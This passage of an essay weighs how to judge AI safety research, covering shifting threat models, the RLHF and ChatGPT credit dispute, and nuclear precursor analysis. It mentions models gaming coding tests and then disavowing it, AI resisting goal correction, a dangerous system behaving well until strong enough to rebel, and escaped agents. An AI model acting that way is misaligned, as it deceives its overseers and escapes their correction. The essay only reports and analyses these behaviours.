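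Language models then changed where people expected an AI system's goals to come from. Developers train these models to predict enormous amounts of human text, and afterwards adjust their behaviour with examples, feedback and rewards. Nobody writes down a complete goal for such a model or can simply read off its aims. The worry now is that training will produce aims that no one intended, in agents that become more capable with each version. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that advanced systems are likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals. That argument can apply whether the goals come from training or from a person who wrote them down.

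### Which of the old concerns still apply

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an online post by a writer using the name Roger, goes through the older concerns one by one. He compares his present views with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, published in mid-2022, about five months before ChatGPT's release. Roger says the list represents his thinking at the time better than anything he wrote himself.

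Roger thinks two of the concerns don't apply to language models. One was that human values are too complicated to specify. He guesses that a passable description of them would take about a gigabyte, which is hopeless for a programmer to write by hand but easy for a language model to learn. The other was that an AI might use concepts so unlike ours that we couldn't tell it to fill a box with diamond. A language model learns what people mean by "diamond" from human text, and it can check whether they want gem quality.

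Other concerns have changed without disappearing. Reward hacking remains a problem wherever developers use reinforcement learning, although they now rely less on scoring formulas written by hand. Researchers also used to fear that an AI would resist having its goals corrected. Roger thinks language models have nearly the opposite fault, because a user can easily talk them into playing a different character, including a dangerous one. He recalls almost no discussion of this among alignment researchers before 2022. Specialists in image recognition had worked on related problems since about 2014, but he says the alignment community mostly wasn't following that work.

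This flexibility also leads Roger to question whether humanity gets only one critical try. A superintelligence built from a language model might behave well 99% of the time and dangerously the other 1%. He thinks people might be able to contain a low enough rate of bad behaviour, much as institutions cope with unreliable members. He gives no evidence that this would work against systems more intelligent than their overseers.

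He says most items on the 2022 list are still valid. His estimate of the danger has fallen by at least half, but he guesses that the work of making AI safe is only 10–20% done and wants the field to more than double its growth rate. His optimism also depends on a stated assumption that superintelligent AI will either be a language model or be able and willing to consult one. If that assumption is wrong, the concerns he has crossed off apply again.

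### What did the earlier writers predict?

Roger describes changing his own mind. Barnett made the more contentious claim that specific people at MIRI should change theirs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett took this as evidence that one part of the problem was easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had believed.

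He did not accuse them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. He attributed two other claims to them:

1. It would be hard to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, in a form that people could consult and build into a machine.
2. It would be hard to make an AI care about what that function recommends.

An AI that understands our values might still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone would not meet the first of these challenges. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to meeting it, since anyone can ask the model whether an outcome is good. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

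Much of the argument concerned Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a chosen outcome happen. The person asks for their mother to be as far as possible from the middle of the building. The building then explodes and hurls her body into the air.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that critics had misread this essay. He said it was about how much information a system's preferences must contain before the system will deliver what we want, which he put at somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits. It did not claim that a superintelligence would lack this information, and he said he would always have expected one to predict human judgments easily. In the discussion of Barnett's post, he compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings that might be part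 of a perpetual motion machine but bring nobody closer to building one.

Barnett answered that this missed his point, because he had explicitly rejected the claim that Yudkowsky was rebutting. Soares came closer to addressing Barnett's point. He said the hard part of specifying values was identifying something a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit, which takes much more than answering everyday moral questions as well as a person can. Another participant noted that we could already phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that this had never solved the problem. Others replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. They disagreed about whether a source of ordinary human judgment would help control something far more capable than a human.

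The original texts give each side some support. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda warns that a system clever enough to work out its operators' intentions might still not pursue them, so Yudkowsky and his colleagues were already distinguishing between knowing what people want and caring about it before GPT-4 appeared. But the agenda also suggests that a system could learn values from data, as it might learn to recognise cats.

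But Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying values as a serious difficulty in its own right. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In his 2017 talk, he placed the critical work both in learning the right values and in connecting them properly to the system that acts on them. The broom in *Fantasia* illustrates a badly specified goal. The 2007 essay's example involves no AI, but the essay opens by sorting genies into kinds, including one for which no wish is safe, and it was natural to read that as a warning about powerful machines.

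Barnett chose these passages to support his case, so they show that MIRI's researchers made the claims but not how much weight they gave them. The early passages he quotes don't state how much of the difficulty lay in specifying values and how much in making an AI care about them, so an evaluator can't work out the split by reading them more closely. Given the theory, GPT-4 was very surprising if most of the difficulty lay in specification, but only slightly surprising if most of it lay in making an AI care.

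The clearest error was about timing. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Language ability came much earlier than anything like that power, which gives researchers years to use it for safety work.

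A year after the post, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to follow its assigned goal to a destructive extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This version is easier to check because it concerns behaviour. The record since then is mixed. Models that cheat on coding tests pursue a score at the expense of what the user wanted, which resembles the broom's behaviour. But they disavow such tactics when asked, which fits the idea of an AI that knows what its users want but doesn't care.

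### Two lines of research and two threat models

Suppose that in 2016 a funder had to choose between two lines of research. Line A studies how to write a goal that a very capable system could safely pursue. Line B studies how to inspect and monitor systems that get their aims from training. If the danger is an agent that has a written goal and suddenly improves itself (threat model 1), A is worth 10 and B is worth 2. If the danger is a trained system that improves gradually (threat model 2), A is worth 1 and B is worth 8.

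In 2016 the funder gives model 1 a credence of 70% and model 2 a credence of 30%:

*A = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3*

*B = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8*

By 2026 its credences are 20% and 80%:

*A = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8*

*B = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8*

A was the better choice in 2016 and B is the better choice in 2026, so the evaluator still has to judge whether 70% was a reasonable credence given the evidence available in 2016.

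Some errors in that figure would not have changed the right choice, because A is the better choice whenever the credence in model 1 is above 7/15, or about 47%. A critic who shows that the evidence supported a credence of only 55% has found a mistake in the funder's estimate, but the funder should still have chosen A.

The evaluator can also ask whether the evidence justifies so large a change. The odds on model 1 fell from 7:3 to 2:8, so if both figures are sound, the evidence of those ten years must have had a likelihood ratio of about 9.3 in favour of model 2. If the evaluator thinks the ratio was only 3, a funder that started at 70% should have fallen only to 44%. Alternatively, if 20% is right for 2026, the funder should have started at 43%, and B was the better choice from the beginning.

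Roger offers a related way to check old credences. People who weigh evidence well can't predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they expected to become less worried, they should already be less worried. His own estimate of the danger kept falling, so he suspects he was too pessimistic at the start. But many of his revisions came from one development, the rise of language models, so they are weaker evidence of this than the same number of independent revisions would be.

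The example assumes that the funder's list includes every danger. By Roger's account, almost nobody listed AI models that anyone can talk into misbehaving. Research on that problem would have scored close to zero in 2016, whatever credences the funder gave to threat models 1 and 2. An evaluator should also ask whether the funder left out a danger that other specialists were already studying.

### Whose threat model should set the score?

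An evaluator could use the credences people held when they made the decision, those they hold today, or a spread of threat models that favours neither. We can see the difference by adding a line C, such as better security at AI laboratories, that is worth 6 under both models.

| Scoring rule | Credence in model 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model of the time | 70% | 7.3 | 3.8 | 6 |
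| Today's threat model | 20% | 2.8 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Even spread | 50% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6 |

Each rule produces a different winner. Scoring by the threat model of the time is fair to the funder, who could not have used evidence from 2026, but it can excuse every error because it takes the funder's beliefs as given. A funder who believed in model 1 for no good reason would get full marks for choosing A. It is also unclear whose beliefs count as those of the time, since Adamczewski found several competing arguments in circulation by 2019.

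A funder deciding whether to renew a grant cares about the danger as it looks now, and today's threat model draws on more evidence than any earlier one. But scoring past judgments against it would penalise a funder who reasoned well in 2016, and today's model may be wrong too. Roger reports that Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence may need up to two more advances as important as the transformer, and such advances could bring back some of the old problems. The 2026 proof by Marklund and colleagues is about agents with fixed objectives. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, still uses the sorcerer's apprentice to warn about the gap between what people ask for and what they intend. If model 1 returned to favour, A's score would rise again even though the research had not changed.

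Using a spread of models shows how much a verdict depends on any one of them. In the example, C is not the best choice at either date, but it is never far behind, and it would have suited a funder who had little idea which model was right. But someone has to pick the models and weights, and a supporter of A could keep adding scenarios in which A does well. The rule also favours safe hedges over research that would be decisive against one danger. Publishing a score for each threat model, as well as the average, would let readers apply their own weights.

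An evaluator should choose which credences to use according to what she wants to grade. To grade the quality of a past decision, she should start from the credences held at the time and check them against the evidence then available, so that a baseless belief earns no credit. To grade the present value of the research, she should use today's credences and check whether the ranking holds across a reasonable range around them. In the example, B stays ahead of C only while the credence in model 1 is below a third, so B's lead in 2026 is fairly fragile.

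### Could anything have counted against the priority?

Sceptics find it suspicious that when one feared danger looks less likely, supporters of AI safety describe another and keep the same priority. In one online discussion, a participant asked why researchers would need new arguments if the old ones had been sound. If researchers can replace the threat model whenever it fails, no observation could count against the priority.

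The reply is that beliefs about a danger ought to change with the evidence. Someone who still expected developers to write an AI's goal by hand, after seeing how they build language models, would be reasoning badly. Another participant pointed out that a new problem also doesn't show that the old arguments were wrong. And some of the change came before the evidence that might have forced it. Christiano and Grace had stopped relying on a sudden jump by 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so they weren't trying to save a theory that language models had cast doubt on.

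After a threat model changes, it can be hard to tell whether people revised a belief or made an excuse. It helps to check whether anyone said beforehand what observation would change the model. If someone did, the change is a response to evidence. Without such a statement, the change may still be sensible, but it counts for little as a successful test.

Under one threat model, a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. Supporters of this model can dismiss good behaviour today as evidence of safety only if a dangerous system is exactly as likely to behave well as a safe one. But then misbehaviour is also equally likely from both, and they can't cite it as a warning. In a more plausible version, a dangerous system would behave well in 80% of tests and a safe one in 95%. Starting from a 50% credence that the system is dangerous, one good result lowers it to about 46% and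 one bad result raises it to 80%, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour but still counts.

The dispute over MIRI's writings produced a few predictions specific enough to be wrong. In 2023, Soares described a test in which a next-generation model is trained only on text from before 1991 and asked what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the model to come up with the idea of directing them towards whatever people would want after careful reflection. But he added that this test was only loosely related to the ability that mattered, and that passing it would not generally mean the AI could solve the problem, so a failed prediction would not have changed much.

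A critic pressed Yudkowsky for a test with more at stake, asking whether either of two observations would contradict his theory. The first was a model that matches top humans at long computer-based tasks, carries out instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down or modify it. The second was a world in which AI has sped up science so much that shops sell artificial strawberries identical to real ones at the cellular level, and everyone is still alive. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to claim that the first has happened. The second would be powerful evidence, but it would come too late for nearly every decision a funder might want it for.

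## Counterfactual credit: what would have happened without the research

Even if an evaluator could confirm that a funder's grantees found a remedy for a real danger and that the remedy prevented a catastrophe, she wouldn't know how much the grants were worth, because someone else might have found the same remedy soon afterwards.

### Replaceability and time brought forward

Research is replaceable if other people would have produced the same result without it. They would usually have taken longer, so the team deserves credit for the effect of having the result between the date it arrived and the date it would have arrived anyway.

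Suppose that a remedy, as soon as it exists, halves the 1% annual risk of catastrophe in the earlier example.

| When the remedy arrives | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| At the start | 4.9% |
| Two years later | 5.8% |
| Never | 9.6% |

Finding the remedy at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points compared with never having it. But if other researchers would have found it two years later, the team that found it first lowered the risk by only about one point.

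Nobody knows the delay exactly. An evaluator might think there was a 50% chance that the remedy would have come one year later, a 40% chance of three years later, and a 10% chance that nobody would have found it within the ten years. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.7 years. The last possibility contributes more than a third of that total, so the credit depends heavily on how likely she thinks it is.

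The value of having a remedy earlier also depends on when the extra time comes. Having it two years earlier prevents no harm directly if no system is dangerous yet, although it gives other researchers longer to build on the remedy. It could matter a great deal once dangerous systems are in use.

An evaluator has to assume the same delay without the research when counting a project's harms as when counting its benefits. If a discovery makes AI both safer and more profitable, its inventor can't claim to have advanced safety by five years while insisting that a company would have found the profitable part within a month. A commenter on *What just happened?* called this "a kind of accounting fraud".

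### When two teams claim the same result

Crediting every team with the difference it made can produce totals that make no sense. A reader of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each can claim credit for the whole company, so their claims add up to twice what they achieved.

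If two laboratories are about to publish the same discovery, each can truthfully say that its work made no difference. Neither then gets any credit for the discovery, or any blame if it does harm.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a joint result so that the shares always add up to the whole. To calculate it, imagine that the teams join the project one at a time, and note how much each one adds when it joins. Then repeat this for every possible order and take each team's average. For a result worth 100 and two teams, A and B, the calculation runs as follows:

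| | Both teams are necessary | Either team is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if A alone had not existed | 100 | 0 |
| Loss if B alone had not existed | 100 | 0 |
| What A adds if it joins first | 0 | 100 |
| What A adds if it joins second | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of B | 50 | 50 |

The Shapley value is useful for adding up the records of several funders without double counting, but it is a poor guide to a single grant. When teams A and B work on a result worth 100, A's Shapley value is 50 whether either team could produce the result alone or both are necessary. If either team is enough and B already has its money, a funder gains nothing by paying for A. If both are necessary and B is certain to do its part, paying for A secures the full 100.

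The method doesn't avoid counterfactuals either, because an evaluator has to know what each team would have achieved alone to fill in the table. She also has to decide which teams to include, since adding a third laboratory that could have made the discovery by itself would reduce each share to a third.

### Did RLHF make AI safer, or only faster?

The best-documented argument of this kind in AI safety is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

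1. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model to predict these choices.
3. They train the language model to write answers that the second model rates highly.

The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He didn't expect simple versions of it to make very advanced AI safe, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a system might act against them too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was more interested in methods that might overcome these problems, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge. But all of these methods learn from expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he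 talked to thought that was impractical. He hoped a working version of RLHF would make the harder problems easier to study.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends that reasoning. It argues that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that few people will listen to warnings about the flaws of a method nobody has tried. It also argues that much of the earlier alignment work addressed problems that RLHF also solves, and was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback.

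Critics object that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that imitation works nearly as well and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became commercially important. He also thinks that avoiding it would have created an "overhang", a gap between what AI systems could do and what people had noticed or paid for, so that progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once people caught up. In a footnote added much later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not the top ten. He thinks it brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

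### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier and was already a huge success, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of that effect.

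Habryka also doubted that anyone else would have developed RLHF so soon. The only other laboratory with a similar system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He recalled that researchers who defended RLHF before ChatGPT had told him that the lack of it wasn't holding back commercial products, and also that the work might well not happen without them.

Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient chat program at a time when most people didn't know how good language models had become, and that they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought that if every cause were credited this generously, the effects of OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and so on would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

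Habryka defended his figure with a rough calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. That leaves $50–125 billion for products to explain.
3. An effect of $10 billion is 8–20% of this amount, which is plausible for the most successful AI product in years.

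Much of the disagreement turned out to be about what counted as investment. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining it so broadly, and said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had increased it by 2–5%. A commenter defending Habryka pointed out that the effects of independent causes don't have to add up to the total variation, because their variances add instead. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

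Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the money's effect. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it went directly towards human-level AI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google.

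These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF caused half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's range implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks, or less if another laboratory would soon have developed RLHF. Christiano's "few days" is for his own contribution, so it isn't directly comparable with either range.

### How much difference did RLHF make to ChatGPT?

Experiments can partly show what would have happened without a piece of research. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and a later version with RLHF. Christiano saw comparisons suggesting that the later version was a real but modest improvement. Other readers pointed out that the two versions may have differed in other ways, and that the earlier one already used human ratings. Some researchers would call that a form of RLHF, so it is unclear what a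 world without RLHF would have looked like.

Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, in early 2023, and it became hostile to some users. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF was the difference between a viable and an unviable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

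In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites stronger-looking evidence from OpenAI, which reported that its human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an RLHF model, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo takes the larger model to have had supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's headline comparison appears to have been with ordinary GPT-3. If so, it can't show that RLHF was better than supervised fine-tuning. Ngo concedes that InstructGPT may have learned to please those particular raters, which could shrink the advantage considerably. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had expected RLHF to fail there because it seemed too easy, and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

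No experiment can show when someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thinks John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided working on it if people had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. He said that an RLHF team at another organisation with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence.

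Christiano thinks the most convincing argument against his work on RLHF is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop it, and meanwhile worked on ideas that suited smaller models. He wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to debate and similar methods, but most of these didn't work well on models as capable as GPT-3, and seem to have started working only on later ones. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundredth of the size that proved necessary. His work did make RLHF available earlier, but researchers could do little with it for some of the time gained.

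### Ngo's wider charge

In August 2026 Ngo's *What just happened?* extended the criticism from RLHF to a decade of alignment research. It argues that people who described their work as alignment did much to advance AI at all three leading companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Geoffrey Irving, who had led RLHF work on language models there, moved to DeepMind and persuaded it to take language models seriously. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment. RLHF was meant to lead to better ways of supervising AI, but Ngo writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came".

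Ngo suspects that the team behind ChatGPT expected someone else to release a similar product if they didn't. But the most likely candidates were also alignment researchers, who justified their own work in the same way. If any one of the three companies would have brought chatbots forward on its own, each can say that it made no difference, even though together they may have brought them forward by years. The Shapley value would give each a third of the responsibility. The total to divide depends on what everyone else would have done, and one commenter noted that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many academics would have continued their work anyway.

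Ngo also rejects the argument from overhangs. He says its supporters speed up whichever part of AI development they happen to work on, and assume that something else will limit progress later. A participant in the discussion replied that this misses the point. Faster progress now brings every level of capability forward, they argued, but it also means AI reaches dangerous levels when less computing power exists. AI then moves through those levels more slowly, and people have longer to respond. Another commenter accepted this logic but thought the timing had been terrible, because AI may begin to speed up its own development just as spending on hardware is growing fastest.

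Ngo mainly accuses alignment researchers of using arguments flexible enough to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He also distrusts Christiano's defence because its original version didn't mention ChatGPT. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

Sam Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI at Anthropic, replied that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and would change course if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted Ngo to count the benefits too. AI systems could now cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and they write out reasoning that people can monitor. Marks thinks safety work probably contributed to this. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals, and that much of what went well was luck.

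If Ngo is right about that, nobody can show that alignment research did more harm than good, or the reverse. His charge of motivated reasoning depends instead on evidence about how people reasoned at the time. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had welcomed a follow-up paper in which OpenAI applied RLHF to writing summaries. Yudkowsky said he liked it because the researchers had anticipated that the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and it moved him slightly towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

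Participants also disagreed about what to compare the field's record with. One suggested that AI would probably be less safe today, at the same level of capability, if the alignment community had never existed. Another agreed, but thought the community might still have done worse than if its members had refused to work on capabilities. Both could be right, because they compare the same history with different alternatives. A third commenter estimated that the community had sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months in total.

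The main premises of the dispute combine things that people can observe with things they can't:

| Premise | What people can observe | What they have to imagine |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF was behind ChatGPT's success | How users rate similar models trained with and without it | How popular ChatGPT would have been without it |
| ChatGPT added about $10 billion of investment | Investment before and after the release | Investment if OpenAI had not released it |
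| Others would soon have developed RLHF | Which independent teams were working on it | When they would have succeeded |
| Early RLHF helped safety research | Which follow-up methods worked, and on what models | What the researchers would have done instead |
| A slower start would have meant faster progress later | Growth in spending and computing power | The pace of progress after a later start |

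More experiments could narrow the disagreement about RLHF and imitation. They would do little to settle whether Christiano's work was good for the world, because two people could accept every observation in the table and still disagree about all five premises.

### Weapons, the Pill and the length of history

The argument about RLHF concerns a method and a product that appeared only five years apart. In the 1960s, two American studies tried to trace a range of technologies back to the research behind them and reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

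*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) describes the Department of Defense's study of its own research. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems, including missiles and a transport aircraft, and identified 710 advances that had made them better than their predecessors. They classed 91% of these advances as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all of the science had a practical purpose, and only about two of the 710 advances (0.3%) came from basic research with no application in view.

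The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then commissioned its own study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. TRACES identified about 340 events and classed 70% as "non-mission" research, which scientists did to understand something rather than to apply it, 20% as research with a practical mission, and 10% as development.

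Much of the difference comes from how far back the two studies went. Project Hindsight mostly covered the 20 years or so before each weapon, while TRACES covered 50 years or more. TRACES found that non-mission research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before an innovation, and that about 90% of it was complete ten years beforehand. A study limited to 20 years would have missed much of this research.

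This effect can be large. Suppose a technology depends on 70 pieces of basic research and 30 pieces of applied work, and that 60 of the basic pieces but only five of the applied pieces are more than 20 years old. Basic research then accounts for 70% of the work over the whole history, but only 29% (10 of 35 pieces) over the last 20 years.

Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science had been enormously valuable over periods of 50 years or more. Their finding was about how soon it becomes useful, which may be what a defence department needs to know when it sets a budget. They did not find that weapons designers could have done without physics.

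The same problem affects ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The first paper on the transformer and the paper in which Christiano and his colleagues introduced their version of RLHF both appeared in June 2017, so a history of the five years before the release would leave them out, while a history of six years would include them. A history of 40 years would also include the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks, and RLHF would be a much smaller part of it.

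The time window can't explain the whole gap between 0.3% and 70%. Project Hindsight counted only a newer weapon's improvements on an earlier one, so it left out the knowledge that both shared. Weapons may also draw less on recent basic science than a contraceptive does. Each sponsor also got a result that supported its own kind of spending. Both studies started from successful technologies, so neither could show how often each kind of research fails to produce one.

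Comroe and Dripps (1976), in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, tried to make the choice of cases less arbitrary. They asked specialists to vote for the most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, took the top ten, and selected 529 key articles that had made them possible. About 62% of these articles described basic research, meaning work on how the body or a disease functions, but only 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time. The share counted as "basic research" can therefore differ by 21 points for the same articles, depending on whether the definition refers to the work's content or its purpose. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) reassessed the study in *Basic Research and Health* and concluded that its method was not reliable enough for others to repeat.

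All three studies identified research that contributed to a technology, but they did not estimate how long the technology would have taken without it. The electron microscope, one of the TRACES cases, shows why this is hard to estimate. Max Knoll and Ernst Ruska built the first one in Berlin in 1931. That spring, Reinhold Rüdenberg, an engineer at Siemens, applied for a patent on the idea. If he thought of it independently, Knoll and Ruska may have brought the microscope forward by only a short time. If he had heard about their work, as Ruska's supporters suspected, we can't use his patent application to judge how replaceable they were.

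## Incidents and intermediate results as stand-ins for the missing outcome

Evaluators can't observe whether a line of research has made a catastrophe less likely, so they look for things they can observe instead. Some study precursors, which are incidents that contain some but not all of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Others use surrogate measures, such as safety test scores, in place of the outcome that matters.

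### How nuclear regulators learn from accidents that did not happen

Nuclear regulators most want to prevent core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. It is too rare for them to learn much by counting cases, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies events that could have led to it.

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes, and the fuel survived. The same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, but the operators there didn't realise for more than two hours, and much of the core melted. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day in 1977, later wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, whose introduction says the two events began almost identically.

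An expert committee had already urged the NRC in 1978 to analyse precursors, and an inquiry into Three Mile Island called for a systematic study of operating experience. The NRC responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, it works roughly as follows:

1. Federal rules require plants to report certain failures and shutdowns. Reviewers discard about 85% of these reports as unimportant.
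2. For each remaining event, an analyst takes a computer model of that plant. The model contains the events that can start an accident, the systems and human actions that can stop it, and the probability that each of these will fail.
3. The analyst treats whatever went wrong as certain. Equipment that worked on the day keeps its usual probability of failure.
4. The model then gives the probability that such an event would go on to core damage.

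An event usually counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage, given that event, is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the probability is at least one in 1,000. When equipment was not working but nothing started an accident, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

The third step guards against outcome bias. A backup generator that starts when needed might have failed, so the plant gets no extra credit in the calculation for the generator's success.

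### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a storm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa with winds that probably peaked near 130 miles per hour. It damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety systems. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running. Outside power returned to the safety systems about 25 hours after it failed.

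Hunter (2021), in *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds*, calculated the probability that this event would lead to core damage. He treated the loss of power and the clogged strainer as certain, and kept the model's failure probabilities for the generators. The result was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. That estimate is over 400 times the threshold for classifying an event as a precursor at this plant.

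In the most likely route to core damage, both generators fail, two systems that could inject water into the reactor also fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. It accounts for about 35% of the total. Hunter also changed his main assumptions one at a time to see how much they mattered:

| Assumption | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 8 in 10,000 |
| The plant has no portable backup equipment | 78 in 10,000 |
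| Operators are five times as likely to make mistakes with that equipment | 19 in 10,000 |
| The generator with the bypassed strainer is twice as likely to stop running | 15 in 10,000 |
| The plant must recover normal power within 72 hours | 11 in 10,000 |

Inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance, and the emergency systems remained functional, so a regulator that looked only for broken rules or damaged fuel might have learned little from the storm. The NRC estimated the risk of a similar event at eight other plants, as its *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* describes, and then sent the lessons to the industry. The row for portable equipment is also evidence about an earlier safety decision, because it gives an estimate of how much worse the plant's chances would have been without that equipment.

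The programme also shows why a count of incidents can mislead. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years. Two of them, including the storm at Duane Arnold, account for about 65% of the total risk. A plant could halve its number of minor faults while its risk of core damage stayed almost the same.

The models can be checked against history only loosely. The NRC's list of significant precursors from 1973 to 2002 gives the probability that each event would have led to core damage. These probabilities add up to about 1.0, including 0.4 from a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and 0.3 from an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978. That total is consistent with the one core-damage accident of the period, at Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out because the damage really occurred. But a total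 of 0.3 or 3 would also have been consistent with a single accident.

### What AI would need for the same calculation

An equivalent figure for an AI incident would require a model of every step between the incident and a catastrophe, with a probability for each. Researchers have described many threat models in words. They have measurements for some early steps, such as how often an AI model tries to cheat on a test, but almost none for the later steps. Nobody has a long record of how often people fail to regain control of an escaped agent, like the records nuclear analysts have of how often diesel generators fail to start.

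Suppose three barriers stand between an incident and a catastrophe: the developer notices in time, it can shut the system down, and outsiders can repair the damage. If each barrier has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If each has a 30% chance of failing, that chance rises to 27 in 1,000. At 3% each, it falls to 0.027 in 1,000. Experts could easily disagree this much about each barrier, and their estimates for the incident would then differ by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, Hunter's 90% range for Duane Arnold covers a factor of 20.

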